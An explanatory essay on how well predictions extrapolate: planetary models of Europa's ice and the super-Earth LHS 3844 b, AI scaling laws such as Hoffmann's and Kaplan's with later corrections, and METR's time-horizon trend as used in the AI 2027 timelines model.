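NASA's Juno spacecraft passed about 360 kilometres above Europa on 29 September 2022, carrying a microwave radiometer designed to study Jupiter's atmosphere. Different microwave wavelengths come from different depths in the ice, so scientists could estimate how quickly the ice warms with depth and where it would be warm enough to melt. JPL's *NASA’s Juno Measures Thickness of Europa’s Ice Shell* (2026) gives an average thickness of about 29 kilometres in the region Juno observed. The Brighter Side's *NASA’s Juno spacecraft offers fresh insight into Europa’s icy ocean* gives an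 uncertainty of about 10 kilometres either way.

A shell less than a kilometre thick is well outside that range, at least for the region observed. However, the 29-kilometre estimate is for a cold, rigid layer of pure water ice in which heat travels only by conduction. A modest amount of salt would reduce the estimate by about 5 kilometres, while a warmer, slowly churning layer underneath would make the whole shell thicker than estimated. Europa Clipper, due to arrive in 2030, carries a radar that can probe the ice more directly.

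### A first look at a super-Earth's surface

LHS 3844 b is a rocky planet 48.5 light years away, with a radius 1.3 times Earth's. It orbits its star every 11 hours, and the same side always faces the star. Its mass is about 2.6 times Earth's if it follows the relation between mass and radius in Valencia and colleagues' models.

Zieba, Kreidberg and colleagues used the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) to observe the planet LHS 3844 b as it passed behind its star three times (*The dark and featureless surface of rocky exoplanet LHS 3844 b*). Each time, the light from the system dropped by about 0.07%, the share that came from the planet. They divided the planet's light into 12 bands between 5 and 12 micrometres and added an earlier measurement from the Spitzer Space Telescope. The combined measurements closely matched a featureless surface at about 1,000 K.

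They then compared the spectrum with laboratory measurements of rocks. The last column gives the mismatch in standard deviations, where a larger number is a worse fit.

| Rock | Silica by weight | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Olivine clinopyroxenite, rich in iron and magnesium | 47% | 1.0 |
| Basalt from Kilauea, Hawaii | 51% | 1.5 |
| A light-coloured granite | 73% | 8.9 |

Zieba and colleagues ruled out a granite surface, even one severely darkened by radiation and small impacts. They also looked for volcanic gases and found that, assuming a cloudless atmosphere, the planet has less than about 0.1 bar of carbon dioxide and less than about 10 millionths of a bar of sulphur dioxide. Venus, by comparison, has 92 bars of mostly carbon dioxide.

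The spectrum fits either fresh, solid rock, which would require recent geological activity, or old powder that has darkened over time, as on the Moon. The Max Planck Institute for Astronomy's *Astronomers Explore the Surface Composition of a Nearby Super-Earth* (2026) reports that the team favours the old surface, because recent eruptions should have released sulphur dioxide. The team has made further observations with JWST to distinguish smooth rock from rough powder.

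Granite is relevant because it is abundant only on Earth, where plate tectonics and water help produce it by repeatedly melting and refining the crust. Zieba concluded that Earth-like plate tectonics is absent or ineffective on LHS 3844 b. This is evidence against the idea that all large rocky planets have plates like Earth's.

It is weaker evidence against moving plates of any kind. Valencia and colleagues had predicted plates even on dry super-Earths, and such a planet could have plates without making much granite. Plate tectonics continually produces Earth's ocean floor, which is mostly basalt. A darkened surface also doesn't have to be very old. Zieba and colleagues estimate that darkening takes only 100 to 1,000 years on a planet so close to its star, while Earth's ocean floor typically lasts tens of millions of years. The lack of gas isn't conclusive either, since gases could freeze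 on the planet's permanently dark side.

Even proof that LHS 3844 b has no plates wouldn't show how mass affects tectonics. In O'Neill and Lenardic's simulations, a planet of this size tends to have a stagnant or episodic lid. Korenaga's theory predicts a stagnant lid because the planet is probably dry, and in the damage theory its hot surface makes plates less likely. A stagnant lid would therefore be consistent with all three models. To isolate the effect of mass, astronomers would need to compare planets of different masses with similar temperatures, compositions and water contents. They would also need a more direct sign of moving plates than the type of rock on the surface.

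### Physics, measurement or luck?

A measurement discriminates between rival models when their predictions differ by more than the likely error, so its value depends on the models as well as the instrument. Mariner 2's simple radiometer returned only a few readings of Venus's disk, but they could distinguish a hot ionosphere from a hot surface. JWST is far more powerful, but several theories of plate tectonics are compatible with what it found on LHS 3844 b.

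| Case | Measurement | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Venus | Brightness towards the edge of the disk | What the atmosphere was made of |
| Moon | How far a lander's feet sank | How deep the dust was |
| Io | Pictures of eruptions | How much of the interior was molten |
| Europa | Temperature at different depths | Whether a warmer layer lies below |
| LHS 3844 b | Type of rock, and limits on gases | Whether it has plates, and the effect of mass |

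Better physics helped most with Io. Peale and colleagues included a source of heat that a comparison with the Moon left out, and they could estimate its strength because astronomers already knew Io's size and orbit well. Physics also helped with Venus, where Sagan doubted the electron density that the rival to the greenhouse model required two years before the flyby. But other scientists had reasonable objections to the greenhouse model, and the calculations available in 1960 didn't persuade everyone. On Europa, both thick and thin shells had seemed physically possible, so scientists needed the measurement to choose between them.

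Luck also helped the successful modellers. Sagan's errors about carbon dioxide and water vapour partly offset each other. Peale and colleagues published just in time for their work to count as a prediction, and Juno happened to carry a suitable instrument to Europa. None of this makes the results less reliable, but it makes the modellers' record look somewhat better than their understanding was.

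These cases also can't show how often planetary models succeed. They are famous because a mission produced a clear answer, and people remember Io partly because the prediction appeared only three days before the encounter. Disputes that went on for a long time and predictions that failed without much notice are less likely to become famous. To calculate a success rate, someone would have to list every prediction that scientists published before a set of missions, including the dull ones, and compare each with the results.

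Kaplan's 1964 table of Venus's properties is a small example of what such a comparison might look like. It gives margins of error for four quantities that scientists later measured more accurately. The table's estimates of rotation period and surface temperature were correct to within their margins. Its radius was 42 kilometres too small, with a stated margin of 30 kilometres, and its surface pressure was too low by about 27 times the stated margin.

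## How well do AI scaling laws hold beyond the runs they were fitted to?

Planetary scientists may wait decades for a spacecraft to test a prediction. AI developers can test an extrapolation sooner by training the larger model, although the largest runs are extremely expensive. These tests show that scaling laws can forecast a model's loss quite accurately when little changes except scale, but forecasts of its capabilities have been much less reliable.

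### The standard formula

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14%.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularized the formula that most later work has used:

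L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a model of limited size.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text. B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from having limited data.
- E is the irreducible loss. It would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can always know which word comes next.

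To use the formula, researchers train models of many sizes on different amounts of text, measure their losses, and find the values of E, A, B, α and β that fit best. They choose the form of the equation beforehand, assuming that limited model size and limited training text each add to the loss according to a separate power law, and that neither affects the other. The constants depend on the training text, the model's design and the training settings, so they apply only to that combination.

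Training takes about C = 6ND floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that a computer performs. With a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Minimizing the loss under that constraint gives the best model size:

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the exponent is 0.5, and developers should increase the model and its data at the same rate.

In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues tried to replicate Hoffmann's fit and reported minor errors in the procedure. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives both sets of constants.

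| Fit | E | A | B | α | β | Best N grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.339 | 0.285 | C^0.46 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 | C^0.51 |

Hoffmann's team had recommended an exponent of 0.50, and the corrected constants imply a value closer to that than the team's own constants do. The two values of B differ by a factor of five, but both sets of constants predict almost the same loss for a 10-billion-parameter model, a size within the range that Hoffmann's team trained. The next table applies both sets to larger models with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that developers usually associate with Hoffmann's study.

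| Parameters | Compute, relative to the first row | Loss (Hoffmann) | Loss (Besiroglu) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1 | 2.105 | 2.131 | 0.03 |
| 100 billion | 100 | 1.897 | 1.955 | 0.06 |
| 1 trillion | 10,000 | 1.794 | 1.878 | 0.08 |
| 10 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.743 | 1.844 | 0.10 |

As scale increases, the terms other than E shrink towards zero, so forecasts of loss at very large scales depend mostly on E. The difference therefore approaches 0.124, the gap between the two values of E.

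### Kaplan against Chinchilla

Hoffmann's team was responding to an earlier extrapolation by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who had concluded in 2020 that the best model size for a given amount of compute, C, grows as about C^0.73. At that rate, a developer with 1,000 times as much compute should use 155 times as many parameters but only 6.5 times as much data. With Hoffmann's exponent of 0.50, the developer should use 32 times as much of each.

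Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann's team tested its own law by training Chinchilla, a model with about 70 billion parameters. It outperformed larger models trained with similar compute. Developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text.

Hoffmann's team could therefore show which advice was better by training a model, whereas nobody could run a comparable experiment on super-Earths. Researchers took another two years to explain why the two laws differed.

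*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduces Kaplan's result and then corrects one part of the method at a time. It analyses more than 900 training runs on two text datasets, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives the exponent for model size at each stage.

| Stage | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
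|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Cost of the last layer included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first row is above 0.73 because Kaplan's team originally found 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update.

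The last layer of a language model turns its internal calculations into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left out this layer's compute, so they understated the total by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

Warm-up is the start of training, when developers gradually increase the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of the model's size. For some small models, that was longer than the best total length of training, so they needed extra text to finish warm-up. The batch size was also the same for every model, which left the small ones with only a few hundred updates.

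These choices distorted the results for small models much more than for large ones, which changed the slope of the fitted line. Hoffmann's team had the better exponent, but they had attributed Kaplan's to learning-rate decay, in which developers reduce the learning rate as training proceeds. Correcting the decay moved Kaplan's exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, so their explanation was largely wrong.

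Pearce and Song focused on the embedding, the part of a model that converts each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan's team did not count the embedding's parameters. By Pearce and Song's formula, the embedding holds about half of all parameters when a model has 10 million others, but only about 5% when it has a billion others and 0.2% when it has 100 billion.

To see how much this mattered, Pearce and Song assumed Hoffmann's formula was correct and used it to calculate the losses of 20 imaginary models, the largest with 1.58 billion parameters outside the embedding. They then counted parameters as Kaplan had and fitted a power law, which had an exponent of 0.74 with Hoffmann's constants and 0.78 with Besiroglu's. They also trained five tiny models. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embedding.

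Their calculation also showed that the best model size, counting parameters as Kaplan did, does not follow a power law at small scales. Kaplan's team had in effect fitted a straight line to a short stretch of a curve and extended it.

The two explanations partly overlap. Pearce and Song found that what to count mattered more than the optimizer settings, whereas in Porian and colleagues' experiments, counting the last layer closed less than half of the gap. The results differ partly because Pearce and Song were trying to explain Kaplan's adjusted exponent, while Porian and colleagues were mainly trying to explain the original one.

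### Forecasts of loss

A stricter test came in May 2026 from Will Held and the Marin project, which develops language models in the open. The team fitted a scaling law to the smaller models in its Delphi series and registered a forecast for the largest before its result was known. That model had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens, using 10^23 FLOPs. According to the description of a smaller model in the series, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and took 300 times less compute than the run.

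Marin's 0.2% error was small compared with the predicted improvement, since with Besiroglu's constants, 300 times more compute would reduce the loss by about 16%. This comparison matters because most of the loss is E, the part that scaling can't reduce, and a 0.2% error would be less impressive if the total hardly changed.

Marin also registered a forecast for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (here, 16 billion of 129 billion). *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the model's loss was lower than the predicted 2.252, which is a better result than expected but still a forecasting error.

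The Delphi models share a recipe that determines the size, data and training settings for each compute budget. Other tests of this kind have also gone well. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a model that starts training with 5 billion parameters and grows to 7.4 billion. At 8 times the largest compute used in the fit, its loss and its score on a set of benchmarks matched the predicted curves.

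The same paper estimates that this method reduces the compute needed, relative to ordinary training, by a factor of 1.8 at the scale of the test run and 2.7 at 10^25 FLOPs, the budget of a modern training run. The second figure requires extrapolating to about 8,000 times the test run's compute and assumes that both methods have the same irreducible loss, so the successful test supports it much less than it supports the first.

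### When the formula has the wrong shape

Errors are larger when researchers want one formula to cover every combination of model size and data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested Hoffmann's formula on two large sets of training runs, Farseer and SK-Grid. They compared it with a formula that has one more constant, k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

If k is 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. For any other value of k, the benefit of a larger model depends on how much data it is trained on. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the measured loss.

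| Runs to predict | Hoffmann's formula (Farseer / SK-Grid) | With k added (Farseer / SK-Grid) |
|---|---|---|
| Within the range of the fitted runs | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.4 / 0.3 |
| Larger models with more data than any fitted run | 2.5 / 5.2 | 2.3 / 0.7 |
| The same, fitted only to small models and short runs | 9.8 / 14.6 | 1.5 / 1.2 |

Hoffmann's formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation in loss within the fitted range, so the close fit did little to indicate the 5% error outside it. The largest SK-Grid test run used only about ten times as much compute as the largest run in the grid. Marin's forecast was more accurate despite extrapolating much further, but it only had to cover models built to one recipe.

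Videau and colleagues traced the errors to the assumption that size and data act independently. In both sets of runs, increasing the two together reduced loss by more than an additive formula allows, and the best value of k was between 0.31 and 0.45. But on Hoffmann's original measurements, k was closer to 1, and adding it barely improved the predictions. The best form of the equation therefore varies between sets of runs, which is an example of structural uncertainty.

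The difference matters more for planning than for predicting loss. When the two formulas are fitted to Farseer and extrapolated a factor of ten beyond the data, their recommended numbers of tokens per parameter differ about tenfold. With the formula that includes k, the recommended number falls as compute grows when the formula is fitted to Farseer but rises when it is fitted to SK-Grid, so even the direction of the trend is unsettled.

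### Which runs to fit

The choice of experiments can also make a law unreliable. Many researchers train every model with the same number of tokens per parameter, which is risky, as Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) show in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. If D is always 20 times N, and α and β are nearly equal, the terms for size and data shrink at nearly the same rate. The fit then can't reliably determine how much of the loss comes from each, and small measurement errors can greatly change the constants.

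A law fitted this way can still work for larger models with the same ratio. Videau and colleagues fitted a separate power law to each ratio and predicted the results of the most expensive runs with an average error of about 1%. Using such a law to choose a different ratio is risky.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, examined how much tuning the small models need. They fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested those laws on models with up to 268 million. For each size, they tried random combinations of settings, such as learning rate and batch size, and kept the best result. They could not estimate a law with 4 or 16 combinations per size. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

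Small models need more tuning than large ones because fewer settings suit them. About 8% of the combinations of settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few settings will tend to underestimate small models more than large ones, much as Kaplan's team did.

Lourie and colleagues found that six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws for loss. This is consistent with Pearce and Song, who studied the exponent for the best model size, and it suggests that the counting method matters less for some purposes than for others.

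A scaling law also depends on the shapes of the models used to fit it. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues released more than 4,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models at different stages of training) from models with up to 2 billion parameters and a variety of widths, depths and training settings. Fitting a scaling law to different selections of these checkpoints changes the recommendations drawn from it, so a law based on one narrow family of models may not suit another.

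### The floor that nobody has reached

Researchers have to estimate E from models whose loss is still falling. Zhao and Ren's margin of error widens with distance from the fitted runs, but it assumes that E is already known. They note that estimating E adds uncertainty, which is tied to the uncertainty about the other constants.

Videau and colleagues' results show how large this uncertainty can be. On the Farseer runs, Hoffmann's formula gave an E of 0.45, while the formula with k gave 0.03. Both fit the data closely. A curve can flatten because it is approaching a high floor, or because its power law is shallow and the floor is much lower. Neither set included a run large enough to distinguish between these explanations.

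Leaving E out isn't a solution. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an interactive page about further training of the Delphi models, notes that fits without this floor predict too low a loss at very large compute. The page also lets readers remove the largest runs from the fit. As they do, predictions for larger models first get worse, and then the fit collapses.

Lourie and colleagues repeated the same fit with different random samples of their runs. The curves agreed near the data but separated further out, because the estimates of E varied greatly. Uncertainty about E can reverse a practical conclusion, such as where to put a model's normalization layers, which keep its internal numbers within a manageable range. Of the two arrangements they compared, pre-norm did better than post-norm at every size they tested. When they let each arrangement have its own E, the extrapolated curves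 crossed and post-norm eventually did better, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they required both to have the same E.

They preferred pre-norm because it was better where they had data and was easier to tune. Nothing in their measurements ruled out the crossing.

### From loss to abilities

Developers and users care less about loss than about whether a model can solve a problem or write working code. If the training text stays the same, models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities, even when they differ in size or design. Lourie and colleagues rely on this pattern and checked it on several tasks. The pattern doesn't hold when the training text changes, and it can't be used to predict which abilities a lower loss will bring.

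Some tasks improve steadily as loss falls, while others level off or get worse. A 2025 study led by Lourie found that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models and found that a smooth average can hide performance gaps between kinds of text, and that these gaps change with scale.

Researchers also disagree about sudden jumps in ability as models get larger. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which seemed absent in small models and present in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the way researchers score answers can produce such jumps.

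Suppose a model must get 30 independent steps right in a row for its answer to count as correct. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and then 99%, its chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1% to 4%, 21% and then 74%. A researcher who sees only the final answers would find almost no ability followed by a rapid rise, even though accuracy on each step improved gradually.

Zhao and Ren give a similar account of apparent jumps. Lourie and colleagues accept that better metrics remove some of the irregularity, but cite later studies in which some remained. Either way, forecasters face a practical problem, because small models that score close to zero provide no trend to extend.

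### Newer ways to forecast abilities

Marin handles this problem in two steps. The team first forecasts a "soft" measure, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer, which improves smoothly even in small models. It then converts this forecast into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to models from other developers. The team could not fit the curve to the Delphi models themselves, because their accuracy stays near chance below about 10^21 FLOPs.

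van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier instead. They give the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and vary the amount of help. Small models then score above zero, and accuracy rises smoothly with both help and scale. The team fits one formula to all these results and uses it to predict how a larger model will do with no help.

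The largest Delphi model answered 25.9% of the problems correctly on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Marin had forecast this model's loss to within 0.2%, but a standard scaling law for its GSM8K score, fitted to models with at most a thousandth of its compute, gave a figure 13 percentage points too low, or about half the true score. The forecast was still 12 points too low when the fit included models with a tenth of the compute. The hinted law came within 3 points without using those larger models.

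Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 to 4.3 points. The worst ordinary forecasts were based on almost no information. One of them, fitted to two small models, predicted nearly 100% accuracy for a larger model that scored 12%.

The hinted forecasts depended on careful measurement. For the GSM8K forecasts, van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra copies of the smaller Delphi models from different random starting points and averaged the results. The extra copies reduced the average error from 10.2 points to 3.3. The method also needs problems with known solutions, which may become scarce as models take on work that people cannot easily do.

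In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a neural network instead of a formula to predict the rest of a training run from its first fifth. They trained the network on records of other models' training. On 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped formula, even though they gave the formula the true future loss.

The hardest test used models from different developers, including one with a different kind of architecture. The standard formula's error was about four times as large on these models as on new runs of familiar ones. Hu and colleagues' network did better, but it used data from the beginning of each run, which someone deciding whether to start a run doesn't have.

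### What the formula leaves out

Hoffmann's formula assumes that every token is new. If a developer runs out of text, the data term, B/D^β, stops shrinking, and a larger model can't reduce the loss below E + B/D^β. With 20 trillion tokens, that limit is 0.07 above E using Hoffmann's constants and 0.03 above E using Besiroglu's, so the two fits give different estimates of how much a shortage of data would matter.

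One person's forum post, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, projects that developers will have a quarter of the training data they need for a model in 2028 and a fifteenth of what they need for one in 2031. If the projections are right, the formula's data term would be 1.5 to 1.7 times as large in 2028 as it would be with enough data, and 2.2 to 2.7 times as large in 2031.

Developers can train on the same text more than once, but repeated text improves a model less than new text does. With enough repetition, a model can begin to memorize its training text, and its loss on new text rises. The formula can't represent this rise, because its predicted loss always falls with a larger model or more training. Some researchers have extended the formula by converting repeated tokens into a smaller number of equivalent new ones.

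Reinforcement learning is a larger omission. After a model has learned from text, developers train it further by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can improve its abilities without reducing its loss on ordinary text, which is all L measures. The Delphi models have had no such training, so Marin's accurate forecast is not evidence about models that have.

van Adrichem and colleagues did include four families of models with further training after the text stage. But nobody had designed those families for studying scale, and the team couldn't tell how much of the forecasting error came from the method and how much from differences between the models.

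The formula also has no term for inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it answers. A model can do better by reasoning for longer or by making several attempts. For example, if each independent attempt has a 5% chance of being right, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of including a correct answer. Zhao and Ren point out that a person or program still has to recognize that answer. The gain therefore depends on how easy the answers are to check, which varies between tasks and does not depend on N or D.

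Inference cost also affects which model is best to build. Marin's recipe is designed to minimize loss for a given training budget, but a developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model with more training, because each answer will cost less.

Researchers usually forecast the combined effect of text training, reinforcement learning and inference by measuring the abilities of finished systems and extending the trend, as they do with time horizons.

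## What happens when measured AI capability trends are projected forward?

Between 2019 and early 2025, the time horizon of the best AI models doubled about every seven months, and since then it has doubled faster. To extend this trend, forecasters have to decide whether it is a straight line on a logarithmic graph. The measurements fit several curves, some of which give very different forecasts within three years.

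### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times paid professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, as they attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks have clear criteria for success that a program can check. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

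AI models then attempt each task several times. For each AI, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

For example, METR estimated in August 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdo's Shortform*, LessWrong). These two figures imply a β of about 0.8. The formula then gives GPT-5 an 86% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an 8-hour one.

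These chances are averages over very different tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, and AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, much like new employees. Someone familiar with the project would probably need less time, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

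### From 50 minutes to a work week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. It put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth in 2024. METR has changed its tasks since then, so the estimates below are not strictly comparable with these.

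| AI model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

The last figure comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

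Estimates of the doubling time vary with the period and the tasks. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave about 210 days for the historical trend, 185 for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, *Time Horizon 1.1*, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The change of tasks alone nearly triples a two-year forecast, since the time horizon grows by a factor of about 295 with a doubling time of 89 days, compared with about 104 with a doubling time of 109 days.

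### Where the tasks run out

By early 2026, METR had too few difficult tasks to measure the best models precisely. It estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), the set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people to measure the length of only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The lengths of the others were estimates, and about a fifth of such estimates are probably wrong by more than a factor of four.

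With so few long tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 depended partly on very short ones. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done well on a few public machine-learning tasks.

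An error that affects every horizon equally has a limited effect on a forecast. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the doubling time is four months, that moves a forecast date by about five months, however distant the date.

ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But lengthening a four-month doubling time by 10% reduces two years' growth from 64-fold to 44-fold, and the gap widens over longer projections. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR's more skilled professionals attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the doubling time could be wrong by more than 10%.

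A minute of human time is also not a constant unit of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. AI models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Some of their apparent progress during that period may therefore come from the scale, but this doesn't explain the growth since then.

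In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR (2026) called the results, together with some additional evidence from Anthropic, consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement". But without an upper limit, the tasks alone could not rule out a jump well above the trend.

### Four ways to extend one trend

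The table shows how many times longer the horizon becomes under four assumptions. If the horizon starts at one work week, each figure is also the new horizon in work weeks.

| Assumption | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 3.3 | 11 | 35 |
| Doubles every 4 months | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less time than the last | 10 | 415 | 3.8 million |
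| Logistic: starts by doubling about every 4 months, levels off at 100 times | 7.5 | 39 | 84 |

The first two curves are exponential and differ only in one parameter. The last three start at almost the same rate but have different equations, so the uncertainty about which to use is structural. After a year, these three range only from 7.5 to 10, a difference far smaller than the margin of error for Opus 4.6. After two years, the highest is more than ten times the lowest.

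The faster-than-exponential curve reaches infinity at a definite date. The first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings take 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months. After t months the horizon has grown by a factor of about (1 − t/40)^(−6.6), which becomes infinite when t is 40. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the curve reaches infinity after 80 months, and if each takes 15% less, after about 27.

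These rates would be hard to distinguish using only the first year of data. Three doublings take 10.8 months if each is 10% shorter than the last and 11.4 months if each is 5% shorter. That is a difference of 17 days, but the two projections reach infinity more than three years apart.

A logistic curve has a similar problem with its ceiling. Raising the ceiling in the last row from 100 to 1,000 times the starting horizon would change growth after one year only from 7.5 to 7.9 times, but growth after three years from 84 to 339 times. METR does not use a logistic curve for the trend over time because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and without a slowdown, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. Of the curves it tried on models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a definite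 date. That comparison covers only the period when the horizon was still under an hour.

Over a few months, the choice of curve matters much less. In late 2025, METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max using an aggressive extrapolation over the next six months. It judged that further development would pose low risk if trends held. Over six months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 2.8, compared with 2.9 if the doubling time starts at four months and shortens by 10% with each doubling. METR added that it could not rule out a significant break in the trend, such as one caused by an algorithmic breakthrough.

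### The timelines model behind "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. A supporting timelines model estimated when AI would match the best programmers at AI companies. One version extended METR's trend until the horizon was long enough for that job, and included AI speeding up research along the way. Its many runs used different values for the doubling time and the required horizon. In some runs, every doubling took equally long, apart from any speed-up in research, while in others each took 10% less time than the one before.

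In June 2025, the writer titotal argued that the result depended mainly on the choice of curve. The table illustrates this objection with a simplified calculation of the months needed to reach a given horizon if the first doubling takes four months, ignoring any speed-up from AI research. A work year is about 2,000 hours.

| Starting and final horizon | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
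|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 2,000 hours | 52 months | 30 months |
| 15 minutes to 20,000 hours | 65 months | 33 months |
| 15 seconds to 2,000 hours | 75 months | 35 months |

If every doubling takes the same time, starting from a horizon of 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes delays the projected date by almost two years. If each doubling is shorter than the last, the delay is less than five months, because the curve reaches infinity after 40 months from any starting point. A modeller who tried many starting horizons under the second assumption would see a narrow spread of dates and might mistake it for strong evidence. Stamenković and Seager's 80,000 planet simulations had a similar weakness, since they all used the same one-dimensional equations.

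titotal also objected that the authors had given little justification for the 10% figure, and that a graph they had publicized did not show the curve their model used. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, replied the same month, acknowledged several errors, including the graph, and revised the model. Lifland still defended the curve in principle. An AI that can complete any task a person can, however long, has an infinite time horizon. If such an AI arrives at some finite date, the trend must become faster than exponential before then.

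This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, if such an AI is possible. But it doesn't show that the bend has started, or that each doubling takes 10% less time instead of 5%, and the forecast depends heavily on both.

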